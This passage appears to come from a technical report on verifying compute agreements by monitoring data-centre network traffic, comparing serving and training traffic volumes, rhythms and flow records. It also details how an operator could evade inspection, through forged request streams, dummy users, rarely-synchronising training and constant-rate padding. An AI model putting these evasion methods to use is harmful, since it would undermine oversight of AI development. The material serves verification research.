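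Agents can also make a serving site receive more data than it sends. The median request in Zheng and colleagues' study had 70,026 input tokens and 188 output tokens. If the agent runs outside the data centre and resends its whole context as plain text, at about four bytes per token, a request of those lengths brings in roughly 280 kilobytes. The answer takes up about 47 kilobytes in the most wasteful streaming format and less than one kilobyte as plain text. A test that expected a serving site to send more data than it receives would give the wrong result here.

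Traffic from batch jobs doesn't follow the rhythm of human use. A customer submits a file of thousands of prompts and accepts the answers hours later, usually at a discount, and the operator runs the job whenever chips are free. No user is waiting for the first word, so the answers can be sent together in one file.

These changes make fixed tests unreliable. A rule that required a day-night cycle would flag a genuine agent platform. A rule that treated regular repetition as a sign of training could flag scheduled tasks, although these usually repeat at intervals of minutes, while gradient synchronization repeats at intervals of seconds. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, 88.3 per cent of recurring tasks belonged to groups that typically repeated at intervals of 30 minutes or less. Thresholds also go out of date. During the year Nixon and colleagues studied, the median answer shrank from a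 few hundred tokens to fewer than a hundred, and the share of requests that did not use streaming grew.

Loosening the thresholds would reduce false alarms but leave more room for a forged stream. It would probably work better for the operator to declare chat, agent and batch traffic separately, because each has narrower norms than the mixture, and for the inspector to update those norms every few months. The operator would still choose the labels, so an inspector should question any sudden rise in the share declared as batch work, which has the fewest regularities to check.

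### The rhythm of a streamed answer

The speed of the chips sets the time between messages in a streamed answer, which is 10 to 100 milliseconds according to Cankaya. Serving software processes many users' answers together in a batch, and each pass of the model adds one token to every answer. Messages from one machine to different users therefore tend to leave at nearly the same time, and a slow pass delays them all.

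To see the streaming rhythm, an inspector needs timestamps finer than 10 milliseconds, taken before any device at the edge has rescheduled the packets. A real service may not have this rhythm, because sending ten tokens per message and holding the answer until it is complete are both ordinary engineering choices. Its absence is therefore informative only if the operator has declared that the service streams.

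### From tokens to bytes

Published estimates of how much external traffic serving produces differ widely, mainly because they assume different packaging. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) assumes compressed tokens at two bytes each. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* uses four bytes, about the length of a token written as plain text, and allows up to three times as much for packaging. Lucid says an AI research tool generated these calculations. Cankaya uses 250 bytes, the size of a streaming message that carries a single token.

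His worked example is a pod of 256 GPUs in 32 servers. DeepSeek has reported that one of its servers writes about 14,800 tokens a second when it does nothing but generate answers. Keeping DeepSeek's ratio of machines, Cankaya assigns 26 servers to answers and six to reading prompts:

26 servers × 14,800 tokens a second ≈ 385,000 tokens a second

385,000 tokens a second × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 gigabits a second

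96 megabytes a second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.3 terabytes a day

With the same users and the same answers, four bytes per token would give 1.5 megabytes a second, or about 133 gigabytes a day, and two bytes would give half of that. The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, and an operator can change the traffic volume greatly within this range by adjusting a software setting. If each message carried ten tokens, they would share one wrapper and the average would fall to roughly 26 bytes per token.

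| Estimate | GPUs | Tokens per second | Bytes per token | Outgoing traffic | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 72 | Up to about 720,000 | 2 | 1.4 MB/s | 20 kB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | About 100,000 | 4, plus packaging | 1–2 MB/s | 14–28 kB/s |
| Cankaya | 256 | 385,000 | 250 | 96 MB/s | 376 kB/s |

The two lower estimates agree per GPU partly by accident, because they assume very different speeds. Images widen the spread: Lucid estimates that prompts full of pictures could bring 30 to 60 megabytes a second into a 72-GPU pod, compared with 5 or 6 for text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic on a small test cluster and saw peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second when it generated one image every two seconds. Text summaries at the same request rate used much less bandwidth, and video left long quiet stretches between bursts. Before comparing a site's traffic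 volume with its declared service, an inspector has to know the message format and the mix of text, images and video, and should ask the operator to report changes to either.

### What cover traffic costs a cheater

Even the largest of these figures is small for a data centre. An ordinary ten-gigabit network port could carry more than twelve times the 0.77 gigabits a second of Cankaya's pod. An operator could match the external volume of a busy service with dummy data and spend almost nothing on bandwidth. The harder tasks would be finding enough endpoints for the traffic, computing its contents and making it plausible.

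Every session needs a user at the other end. If each user receives a token every 10 to 100 milliseconds, a pod writing 385,000 tokens a second is streaming between about 3,900 and 38,500 answers at the same time. At 410 tokens per answer, it completes more than 900 requests a second, or around 80 million a day. The entire platform in Nixon and colleagues' trace averaged about 17 million requests a day, and the pod would write as many tokens in 76 days as that platform wrote in a year. A site that claims to run many such pods at full load is therefore claiming a very large user base. Those users should show up in accounts, payments and network addresses, and an inspector can ask who they are.

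Filling dummy sessions with random bytes takes almost no computing, but the bytes would fail any check of what the messages contained. Genuine answers use chip time that the cheater wanted for training, and how much they use depends on the model. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, two models each received about 9 per cent of requests, yet one typically occupied more than 13 times as many GPUs as the other. Token counts from an unidentified model are therefore a poor guide to how much computing was needed, so the inspector has to establish which model wrote the answers.

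### How realistic a forged stream can be

Engineers routinely create artificial request streams to test new serving systems, and have become good at it. Older methods drew arrival times from one formula and prompt lengths from an unrelated collection of chats. Xiang and colleagues found that such streams were easier to serve than real traffic. In one test, they led engineers to provide 12 machines when the real traffic needed 24. Xiang and colleagues' own generator, which imitates individual customers and combines their requests, led to an estimate of 25. Zhang and colleagues' generator can replay recorded requests or produce new ones from fitted statistics, and the replayed and new requests have similar arrival patterns.

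The evidence for this realism is limited. Zhang and colleagues compared plots of 1,000-request samples, and a stream that resembles real traffic for 1,000 requests might not do so for several months. On the other hand, these tools were built to produce useful benchmarks, not to deceive an inspector, and a state with a strong reason to cheat would put more effort into making its traffic look real.

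Realistic request contents are also publicly available. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) accompanies the release of 10,056 recorded agent sessions, with every message and tool call intact so that others can resend the exact requests. Inspectors can check a cluster's traffic for copies of this public data, but they have nothing to compare against if an operator replays private logs from an earlier, genuine service.

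A match with published statistics is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Suppose 95 per cent of honest services pass some statistical test and 90 per cent of competent forgeries pass it too. A pass multiplies the odds that the site is honest by 95/90, or about 1.06. A forgery is twice as likely to fail as an honest service, so a failure doubles the odds of cheating. That justifies questions but is far from proof, especially since honest services vary so much.

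### Patterns that are harder to match

An inspector can learn more from how measurements vary together than from their averages. Xiang and colleagues divided traffic into three-second windows and compared the number of requests in each window with their average length. In real traffic the two often varied together, because a surge usually came from a particular customer with characteristic prompts. Older methods of generating artificial traffic matched the overall averages but mostly failed to reproduce this relation. Xiang and colleagues' generator reproduced it much better, so the test would catch a crude forgery but might miss a careful one.

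The relation between load and delay is harder to imitate, because it depends on what the chips are doing. Nixon and colleagues measured the wait between a request and the first token of the answer. Among the slowest tenth of requests, this wait rose sharply once a machine's load passed a certain level, especially for long prompts. The time to write the rest of the answer depended mainly on its length and barely on the load. If the declared users are fake and the chips are busy with something else, the operator has to make first-token delays rise and fall with a workload that doesn't exist, while keeping the writing time proportional to the length of each answer.

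The inspector needs data on individual machines to use this. The relation can disappear across a whole site, because operators add machines when demand rises and spread requests among them. Reusing work from earlier turns also shortens the first delay, so a long prompt in a continuing conversation may get a quick answer. Operators can already record much of the data needed. Most of the Microsoft 365 logs in *Understanding KV Residency* identify the server instance that handled each call and the number of reused tokens, without including users' messages. Because the operator supplies these logs, the inspector would have to check some of their times against readings from a tap.

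Cancellations might offer a similar check. Users press a stop button when they have read enough or see that the answer is going wrong, and the connection closes or the stream ends early. Long answers give them more time to do so. If 1 per cent of the remaining users gave up each second, about 5 per cent of five-second answers would end early, and about 45 per cent of one-minute answers. Dummy clients would not show this pattern if they always waited for the last token, or if they cancelled at random regardless of the answer's length.

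Public data on cancellations are scarce. BurstGPT records failed requests, which exceeded 5 per cent of ChatGPT conversations on average, and Nixon and colleagues' trace gives start and completion times, but neither shows which answers users stopped. An inspector would first have to measure the normal pattern of cancellations on services that are not under suspicion, and repeat the measurement as agents replace human readers, because agents have no reason to cancel out of impatience.

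## How training traffic differs inside the cluster

An operator who used dummy users to disguise training would still have to explain the traffic between its machines. Pre-training leaves traces there that are harder to avoid, because machines training one model together must keep synchronising its weights.

### One training step

Suppose four pods each hold a full copy of a model and train it on different text, an arrangement called data parallelism. Each pod runs its text forward through the model, then works backward through the layers to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per weight. The four gradients differ because the texts differ, so the pods must average them before updating the model.

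A common way to compute it is to arrange the pods in a ring. Each pod cuts its list into quarters and passes one quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After three rounds, every pod holds the finished total for one quarter of the list. Three more rounds carry the finished quarters around the ring until every pod has all four. Each pod has then sent six quarters, or one and a half times the size of the gradient. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, give the general formula for *d* participants:

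bytes sent per participant per step = number of weights × bytes per value × 2(*d* − 1)/*d*

With many participants, each sends almost twice the size of the gradient.

Engineers often start the exchange before the backward pass has finished, so computing and communicating overlap. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme in which the machines sum the gradients layer by layer and then share the updated weights. In one training step of Llama 8B, a small Meta model, each GPU took part in 202 group exchanges. These fell into only 15 distinct types, three of them negligibly small.

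Two other kinds of exchange occur when a model is too big for one chip. In tensor parallelism, several chips split the arithmetic of each layer and combine their results several times per layer. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass intermediate results, called activations, from one to the next. In Li and colleagues' training runs, on models of 39 to 145 billion weights, tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99 per cent of the bytes sent. Engineers usually keep that traffic within a machine or pod, and serving a large model requires the same kind of exchange. An inspector who added up all the internal traffic would therefore mostly measure traffic common to training and serving. Gradients are easy to distinguish only on the links between copies of the model.

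### The rhythm on the links

Li and colleagues recorded the data that one GPU sent while training the 145-billion-weight model, and found that transmission and silence alternated regularly. The software splits each step's text into small portions, and the GPU sends one burst for each portion during the forward pass through the model and another during the backward pass, with the same durations each time. Gradient synchronization adds a slower cycle, once per step. A serving pod's traffic also has a fast cycle, because its chips run the whole model for every new token, but the pod does not need to pause for other pods every few seconds.

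Communication bursts can take up a large part of each training step. In production jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs at a company that worked with Li and colleagues, communication took up to 20 per cent of each step for one model and up to 55 per cent for another.

Ordinary cloud traffic is predictable in total but random in detail. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) notes that in training, the design of the model and the way engineers divide it among chips fix the source, destination and size of each transfer in advance. Training traffic is also repetitive. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyses a real training run on 256 GPUs and finds that data flows competed for the same links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 distinct patterns.

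This predictability can also help an honest operator. If an agreement permits small training runs, the operator can disclose the model's design and how it is divided among the chips, and the inspector can calculate the expected traffic before the run starts. The volumes that Li and colleagues calculated closely matched those they measured. The operator would have to explain traffic well above the calculated amount.

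### Reconstructing steps from flow records

An inspector can see this structure without reading the messages. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, built a tool for a cloud company that rents out GPUs and can't see its customers' code. The tool uses only flow records copied from the network switches, which give each transfer's start time, duration, size, source and destination.

The tool first groups GPUs that exchange data with each other. Switches can't record traffic that stays inside a server, so the tool also merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. From one minute of records on a 2,880-GPU cluster, it found 19 training jobs, which the customers confirmed.

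It then examines the transfers between each pair of GPUs. Gaps between transfers are much shorter within a step than between steps, so a statistical method that detects sudden changes can find where each step ends. If a pair's transfers within a step are all the same size, the pair is passing activations along a pipeline. If the sizes vary, it is synchronizing gradients. Gradient synchronization links whole groups, so the tool can correct mistakes by inferring that if GPU A synchronizes with B, and B with C, then A and C belong to the same group. On five jobs of 1,024 GPUs, the tool classified every pair correctly from one minute of records, compared with 96 per cent of pairs without the correction.

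Finally, it treats the end of the gradient traffic as the end of each step. Jiang and colleagues compared the reconstructed timeline of one 1,024-GPU job with the machines' own logs and found an error of at most 0.3 per cent, which would be 30 milliseconds for a ten-second step.

These results show how much structure flow records contain when nobody is hiding it. But Jiang and colleagues tested the tool only on training jobs, and it only had to work out each job's internal arrangement. An inspector therefore can't infer from its accuracy how often it would mistake a serving cluster for a training one. An operator could also fill the silences between bursts with dummy data.

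The method also needs records of individual transfers, for which byte counters are a poor substitute. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports measurements from a Japanese cluster used to develop language models, where the switches reported once every 60 seconds, too seldom to show individual bursts. When two jobs shared switches, the counters also could not show which job had produced the traffic.

### The volume gap

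Even without any rhythm, the number of bytes passing between pods can distinguish pre-training from serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. They assume two bytes per gradient value and ten seconds per step:

671 billion values × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes per step

1.34 terabytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 134 gigabytes a second in each direction

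Sarbakysh and Moskvin round this to 100 gigabytes a second, since step times vary widely. Their 72-GPU serving unit needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, so training needs somewhat less than 100,000 times as much bandwidth.

Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 GPUs. Each training step took about 6.2 seconds, which gives 131 gigabytes a second per pod in each direction. They estimated that the same pod would need only 85 kilobytes a second to serve users, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much.

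The training figures are almost equal, but the ratios differ by a factor of about 16 because Scher and Thiergart assume that each GPU serves about 310 tokens per second, rather than up to 10,000. Both calculations are based on tightly packed tokens. Cankaya's 256-GPU pod sends each token in its own 250-byte message, so it needs 96 megabytes a second, and DeepSeek-R1's training traffic is only about 1,400 times as large. An inspector can widen the gap considerably by requiring the operator to send tokens in a compact form between the pods and the site's gateway.

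The training figures are averages, so they depend on the length of a step. If a pod processes twice as much text before each exchange, the step takes about twice as long and the average rate halves, but each burst stays the same size. The figures are also calculated for a pod that sends its gradient once per step. Exchanging gradients in a ring would nearly double them.

### A test on four GPUs

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers rented in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The servers each had two A100s, an older Nvidia GPU model, and were joined by a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database.

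For the training runs, they further trained two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. They spread the weights across all four GPUs, so the servers exchanged weights as well as gradients in every step. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. The graphs show an almost flat line, but the data moved in short bursts close to the full speed of the link.

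Serving needed far less bandwidth. A 70-billion-weight model answering one text request every two seconds produced around 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, and video also stayed below one megabyte a second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin derived two alert rules from these measurements. One fires when traffic between the servers stays above one megabyte a second, and the other when it exceeds two gigabytes in an hour. The hourly rule is stricter for steady traffic, because it allows an average of only about 0.56 megabytes a second. Text serving at 10 kilobytes a second produces 36 megabytes an hour, while the training runs would reach the hourly limit in about a second. The researchers consider the hourly total more reliable, because a burst between two 15-second readings may not trigger the rate alert but still adds to the total.

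These limits are too low for heavy image traffic. If the image service had stayed at its peak for an hour, it would have sent about 2.5 gigabytes and set off the hourly alarm. A site producing images for many customers would exceed both limits all the time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend setting separate limits for each kind of service. They suggest that the inspector start with a default of 1 to 10 megabits a second (one megabyte is eight megabits) and that the operator be able to argue for more.

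Even text serving broke the rate rule once, when the server first loaded its model. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which is 70 times the hourly allowance. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose allowing rare bursts, judging totals over longer periods, or loading models through a server that the inspector trusts and that checks each file first. They also point out that loading moves data in only one direction, whereas in gradient synchronization each machine sends about as much as it receives. An inspector should therefore record traffic in each direction separately.

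Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the experiment's limitations. Four GPUs are a tiny fraction of a real cluster, and models that fit on one or two GPUs need little of the internal traffic that large models create. They tested no ordinary research experiments, which use a significant share of AI companies' chips. Their program watched only the main Ethernet port and the connections inside each server. It ran on machines the operator would control, so they call this version "trivially spoofable". The experiment therefore supports the size of the volume gap, at least for small models, but gives little evidence of how well the monitoring would work against an operator who cheats.

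### Training that synchronizes rarely

The volume gap shrinks if the pods synchronize less often. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* shows why researchers wanted this. Over a typical home connection, computers that synchronized after every batch of text could train a model of only about 600 million weights if each exchange had to finish within ten minutes. In low-communication training, each group of machines instead takes many steps on its own copy of the model. The groups then share the total change each has made since the last exchange, average these changes, and continue from the same new weights. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training.

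Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried DiLoCo on their two servers, synchronizing every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and the steady two gigabytes a second gave way to bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes a second separated by long silences. Their rules still flagged the run, because the bursts were 150 to 200 times the limit of one megabyte a second and the total equalled 50 hours' allowance. They describe the attempt as naive and did not test whether a cheater could do better.

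If DeepSeek-R1 synchronized every 500 steps, and each step still took ten seconds, an exchange would occur about every 83 minutes. Traffic would average about 270 megabytes a second, still almost 200 times that of the 72-GPU serving unit, but an inspector would have only about 17 exchanges a day from which to recognize a regular pattern. The best evidence would be large two-way exchanges that recur at regular intervals and involve many pods at once.

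Compression reduces the traffic further. Scher and Thiergart consider a case in which Llama 405B synchronizes a hundred times less often and each exchange carries a hundredth of the data. Each pod then needs an average of about 13 megabytes a second, which is 150 times their estimate for serving but only about a seventh of the traffic of Cankaya's pod. At a site like Cankaya's, an inspector could not tell training from serving by volume alone. Scher and Thiergart stress that their estimate is rough. The experiments that synchronized a hundred or more times less often without much loss of quality used models of 150 million to about one billion weights, and the hundredfold compression was achieved in fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that has already been trained. Nobody had shown that the two savings could be multiplied.

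More recently, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say that such methods reduce communication between GPUs by a factor of 1,000 or more. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) estimates how much bandwidth a model with five billion weights needs between two data centres to keep its chips busy 95 per cent of the time. With one-second steps, ordinary training needs 198 gigabits a second, a version of DiLoCo needs 3.3, and the same version with compressed updates needs 0.84. With five-second steps, the compressed version needs 0.17 gigabits a second, or about 21 megabytes. That is about 15 times the traffic of the serving unit in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's example, even though the model is less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-R1.

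By late 2026, low-communication training is established for models with a few billion weights, but the results described here do not show that it works for models with hundreds of billions of weights on links with only the bandwidth a serving pod needs. Scher and Thiergart think better methods are unlikely to close the gap between gradient and token traffic completely, but they expect that inspectors will have to revise their limits over time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin are less sure, and warn that further advances may let training run below the limits.

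### Serving that resembles training

The gap can also shrink when honest serving sends large amounts of data between machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's text model fitted on one server, but companies often spread a large model over dozens of GPUs in many servers. If the inspector's meter sits between two parts of the same model, it measures activations instead of tokens. In Llama 405B, the activations passed between layers take up about 33 kilobytes per token, while the token itself takes up about two bytes. At Scher and Thiergart's serving rate of 40,000 tokens a second, the link between the two parts would carry about 1.3 gigabytes a second, in the same range as the training runs on four GPUs. An inspector must therefore draw the boundary around all the machines that hold one copy of the model.

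Splitting a service into prompt pods and answer pods adds an even larger flow. The key-value cache for Llama 405B needs roughly half a megabyte per prompt token, because each of its 126 layers stores about 2,000 numbers at two bytes each. A prompt pod processing 40,000 tokens a second would send about 20 gigabytes a second to its partner answer pod, only six or seven times less than the training figure of 131 gigabytes a second. The pod would send less if users' conversations reused cached work, but the flow would still be far above any limit based on tokens.

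Which pods send data to which can help distinguish training from serving when traffic volume does not. Caches travel in one direction, from a prompt pod to an answer pod, while pods that synchronize gradients exchange similar amounts in both directions. The operator can declare each pod's role, and the inspector can check that no data flows between two answer pods, though this is harder if roles change often. *MoSE* (2026) proposes a network whose connections change as a cluster switches between training and serving. In one simulation, the cluster kept the connections suited to serving while carrying mostly training traffic, and the load on the busiest link was about 63 per cent higher than with connections suited to training. A serving layout thus slows training but does not prevent it, so the wiring is only weak evidence of what a site does.

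Mixture-of-experts models weaken evidence based on regularity. For each token, a small component inside the model chooses a few of many specialized parts called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so the data each chip sends depends on the text. Li and colleagues call this traffic semi-predictable. During training, each such layer has two exchanges in the forward pass, one to the experts and one back, and two in the backward pass that follow the same routes. The last three exchanges can be calculated from the first. Serving has only the forward pass, so it would lack the repeated exchanges of the backward pass.

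An inspector could in principle look for the repeated routes, but would need byte counts for every pair of chips inside the pod, where tapping is hardest. The routes also become more even, and so less distinctive, as training progresses. Irregular traffic between chips is therefore not evidence of serving. However, Sarbakysh and Moskvin's mixture-of-experts run was as visible in total traffic volume as their other training run.

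### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because most of the chips may only be writing answers to practice problems, which is the same work as serving. These chips don't need to synchronize gradients. A smaller group uses the scores for those answers to update the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this as a weakness of their method and leave open whether bandwidth limits would stop it. Training only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA, is also hard to classify because the gradients are much smaller.

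Scher and Thiergart describe a possible future in which most of the compute used in training goes into generating data for models to learn from, and little goes into updating weights. Bandwidth limits would then restrict the weight updates but not the data generation. A site doing a great deal of reinforcement learning would comply with an agreement that covers only pre-training, but if the agreement covers all training, measuring traffic between pods is not enough to check compliance.

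Reinforcement learning still leaves some evidence. The chips that update the model must periodically send new weights to the machines that generate answers, so an inspector who saw files of the same size arriving every hour at a declared serving site would have reason to ask why. This test is weak for a company that hosts thousands of models and loads them all day, and LoRA updates are small enough to escape notice. The practice problems also come from programs inside the site, and the answers go to scoring programs instead of users, so a cluster that mainly does reinforcement learning may generate many more tokens than leave the building.

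## What constant-rate shaping hides and what it costs

Pre-training can be recognised on the links between pods by the rhythm and volume of its traffic. Constant-rate shaping removes the rhythm but not the volume, so it hinders an inspection based on timing far more than one based on counting bytes.

### How a shaped link works

The sending equipment sends one fixed-size unit at regular intervals. It fills each unit with real data waiting in a queue or, if the queue is empty, with dummy data. Encryption makes real and dummy units look alike on the line. The receiving equipment decrypts them all and discards the dummies.

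*RFC 9347* (Hopps, 2023), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, specifies a constant-rate mode for IPsec, a common set of protocols for encrypting traffic between sites. The user chooses a bandwidth and a packet size, and the equipment sends packets at a fixed rate equal to the bandwidth divided by the packet size. At 2 gigabytes a second with 1,500-byte packets, that is about 1.33 million packets a second, or one every 0.75 microseconds.

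Earlier IPsec padding put one real packet in each unit, so sending a 40-byte packet in a 1,500-byte unit added overhead of 35 times the packet's size. The newer standard lets a unit carry several small packets or a slice of a large one, and the equipment pads only when no data are waiting. On a full link, the only overhead is headers, which add about 4 per cent with 1,500-byte units and 0.65 per cent with 9,000-byte units.

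Most links are not full, and dummy data soon outweigh the headers. A link that runs at rate R for a time T sends R × T bytes. If V of those bytes are real, the rest are dummy data, and

overhead = (R × T − V) / V

Shaping also delays data. If real data arrive at a rate A, faster than R, for t seconds, the queue grows to (A − R) × t bytes and the last byte waits (A − R) × t / R seconds. Training traffic in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test moved in bursts at close to the link's full speed of 12.5 gigabytes a second. If a training step takes one second and sends 2 gigabytes in a 0.16-second burst, the last byte waits 0.84 seconds on a link shaped to 2 gigabytes a second. If the machines must sit idle until the exchange finishes, the step grows from 1 second to 1.84. Setting the link to 12.5 gigabytes a second would avoid the delay but raise the overhead to 525 per cent, and the traffic would be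 even further from what a text service needs.

### Systems that shape traffic at high speed

*ditto* (Meier, Lenders and Vanbever, 2022) shapes traffic with commercial programmable switches, for organizations that fear wiretaps on the long-distance cables between their sites. Each switch sends packets in a short repeating pattern of sizes, for example 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. For every entry in the pattern, it keeps one queue of real packets and another filled with dummies, and it sends a dummy only when no real packet of a suitable size is waiting. The link carries 100 gigabits a second at all times.

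Recorded internet traffic passed almost without loss at up to 60 gigabits a second, and packets of equal size at up to 90, which gives overheads of 67 and 11 per cent. At 10 gigabits a second of real traffic the overhead would be 900 per cent, but dummy data cost almost nothing on a link the operator already owns and doesn't otherwise fill. The main expense is switch ports. Each protected link typically uses two extra ports, so a 64-port switch can protect about 20 links. Inspectors shouldn't expect the price to deter operators from padding their traffic.

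*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to avoid filling the whole link. It measures its queue at fixed intervals, adds random noise to the measurement and sends that many bytes. When the noise is positive, the system adds dummy data to make up the difference, and when it is negative, some real data wait for a later interval. *NetShaper* compares this with a constant-rate link sized for 1,000 people watching videos at once. At 1.7 megabytes per viewer every five seconds, that link always carries 340 megabytes a second. A typical video in the paper's collection needs only about 0.1 megabytes a second, so the overhead, measured as the ratio of dummy to real data, would be around 3,400 with one viewer and 2.4 with a thousand. The NetShaper system had roughly a thousandth of the constant-rate link's overhead.

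The noise provides differential privacy, which means that, apart from a very small chance of failure, any observation is at most e^ε times as likely under one stream of traffic as under a similar stream. This limit loosens as the observer collects more data. With ε set to 1 for a five-second window, ε reaches 8.9 after five minutes and 38.8 after an hour, when the factor is about 7 × 10^16 and the limit rules out practically nothing. An observer may still be unable to read the traffic after an hour, since Sabzi and colleagues found that settings with an ε of 200 were enough to defeat the best classifiers they had.

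The more important limitation for an inspector is that the guarantee is designed for similar streams, so this kind of noise can hide which video someone is watching but cannot make a training link look like one that serves text. In the video tests, streams counted as similar if they differed by at most 2.5 megabytes over five seconds. Training at 2 gigabytes a second sends 10 gigabytes in that time, 4,000 times as much. The noise has to grow in proportion to the difference it must hide, from about 18 megabytes per measurement to 72 gigabytes, but a 100-gigabit link can carry only 12.5 gigabytes in a one-second interval.

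According to *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, the documentation of the open-source IPsec program strongSwan, the Linux kernel has been able to pack and split packets as the IPsec standard describes since version 6.14, but it does not yet support the constant rate. An operator with constant-rate links has therefore probably installed special equipment, and an inspector can ask who chose its bandwidth setting and why.

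### What disappears and what stays visible

On a shaped link, the inspector loses all evidence that depends on the timing or size of messages. Dummy data fill the pauses between training steps, which the LLMPrism tool needs to reconstruct a job. They also hide the bursts of a business service, the quiet hours of a chatbot and the timing of streamed answers. In Sabzi and colleagues' tests, a classifier that identified videos from unshaped traffic with 99 per cent accuracy fell to 2.5 per cent under constant-rate shaping, no better than guessing among 40 videos. Meier and colleagues varied the real load on their link from 0 to 100 gigabits a second and found nearly the same spacing between outgoing packets at every load.

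If the operator shapes both directions to the same rate, the inspector can also no longer compare them, which helps to tell gradient synchronization from one-way cache transfers. Equal flows on a link that the operator has declared one-way are worth asking about, because the return direction would need little capacity.

An observer can still see the rate and when it starts, stops or changes. Sabzi and colleagues' system closes its connection after a period without traffic, so a connection opened for a single job would reveal how long the job lasted. Hopps also describes a mode that slows down when the network is congested, and cautions that its changing rate "is not private". The changes are harmless only if the hidden traffic isn't causing the congestion. If a shaped link shares switches with large training exchanges, its rate might dip in time with them, so an inspector should record small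 variations even when the rate looks constant. The standard allows the strictly constant mode only on paths that the user fully controls, as an operator does inside its own building.

An inspector can also still see which links are busy. Suppose 10 of a site's 100 inter-pod links carry training traffic at 2 gigabytes a second. If the operator shapes only those ten, they stand out. Shaping all 100 at the same rate hides which pods are working together, but it raises the overhead to 900 per cent and leaves the inspector with 100 suspicious links instead of ten.

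### Padding can only add

Dummy data add to real data, so the real volume on a link cannot exceed the total, R × T. A low total therefore shows that little real data crossed the link. With a high total, the real volume could be anything up to that limit.

Meier and colleagues list as a limitation that their system "only makes packets larger". In their example, two links in a row both run at 100 gigabits a second. One sends only 1,500-byte packets, about 8 million a second, and the other sends only 64-byte packets. Any real packet that crosses both must be at most 64 bytes long, so the real traffic crossing both is at most about 4 gigabits a second. They consider this harmless in practice because both links would normally use the same pattern. An inspector can still use the reasoning, because the tightest limits on packet size and packet rate anywhere along a path apply to all traffic that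 travels the whole path.

Smoothing traffic does little to defeat a check on its volume. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's unshaped training runs already looked like a flat line on their slow meter, but the traffic volume still revealed them as training.

An IPsec tunnel can pack small packets together so that they share headers. A 40-byte packet then takes up about 42 bytes, compared with 84 on an ordinary Ethernet link. This could roughly halve the traffic of a service that sends many tiny messages. Packing does almost nothing for gradients, which travel in large packets, so it widens the gap between serving and training traffic.

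An operator who wants a lower rate has to send less real data, which requires low-communication training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's run with rare synchronization moved about 100 gigabytes. Their ordinary run would need about 83 minutes to move 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second. If the run with rare synchronization lasted as long, shaping would turn its spikes into a steady 20 megabytes a second, which is 2,000 times what their text service used and 20 times their proposed limit.

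Constant-rate shaping would also hide the regular two-way spikes, which are the best evidence of training that synchronizes rarely. The inspector would then have only traffic volume to go on, which would fail at a site like Cankaya's, where a pod's normal service already takes 96 megabytes a second. Shaping therefore harms inspection most where serving uses a lot of bandwidth and training uses little, which strengthens the case for compact token formats.

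### A link that runs 200,000 times too fast

A link between two servers might need 10 kilobytes a second for text serving but run at a steady 2 gigabytes a second. It would then carry about 173 terabytes a day, less than one gigabyte of it for serving. If everything else were dummy data, there would be about 200,000 times as much dummy data as serving traffic, an overhead of about 20 million per cent. The operator may have an honest reason for running the link this way, and the inspector can check each likely one.

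To keep the link full by loading models, the servers would have to load a 140-gigabyte model more than 1,200 times a day, since each load takes 70 seconds. All the traffic would also go one way.

The service might be producing images. If they were like those in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, 2 gigabytes a second would be about 1,400 images a second. Those images would also have to leave the building, and a tap at the edge would count them.

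A more plausible explanation is that one server processes prompts and passes the key-value cache to the other, which generates the answers. With a model the size of Llama 405B, 4,000 prompt tokens a second would fill the link. If this explanation is true, little traffic will enter or leave the pair.

The operator could also say that it pads the link for confidentiality, and that full-speed padding costs nothing because the link is already there. This answer has a precedent in Meier and colleagues' system, which works the same way. But if a text service never exceeds one megabyte a second, a link that always runs at that rate hides its users' activity as well as one that runs 2,000 times faster.

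The inspector can therefore ask the operator to lower the rate. If the link carries mostly dummy data, the operator loses nothing by agreeing. If it carries gradients, each exchange would take 2,000 times as long. Constant-rate shaping hides the gradients only if the inspector has already accepted a high constant rate as normal for serving.

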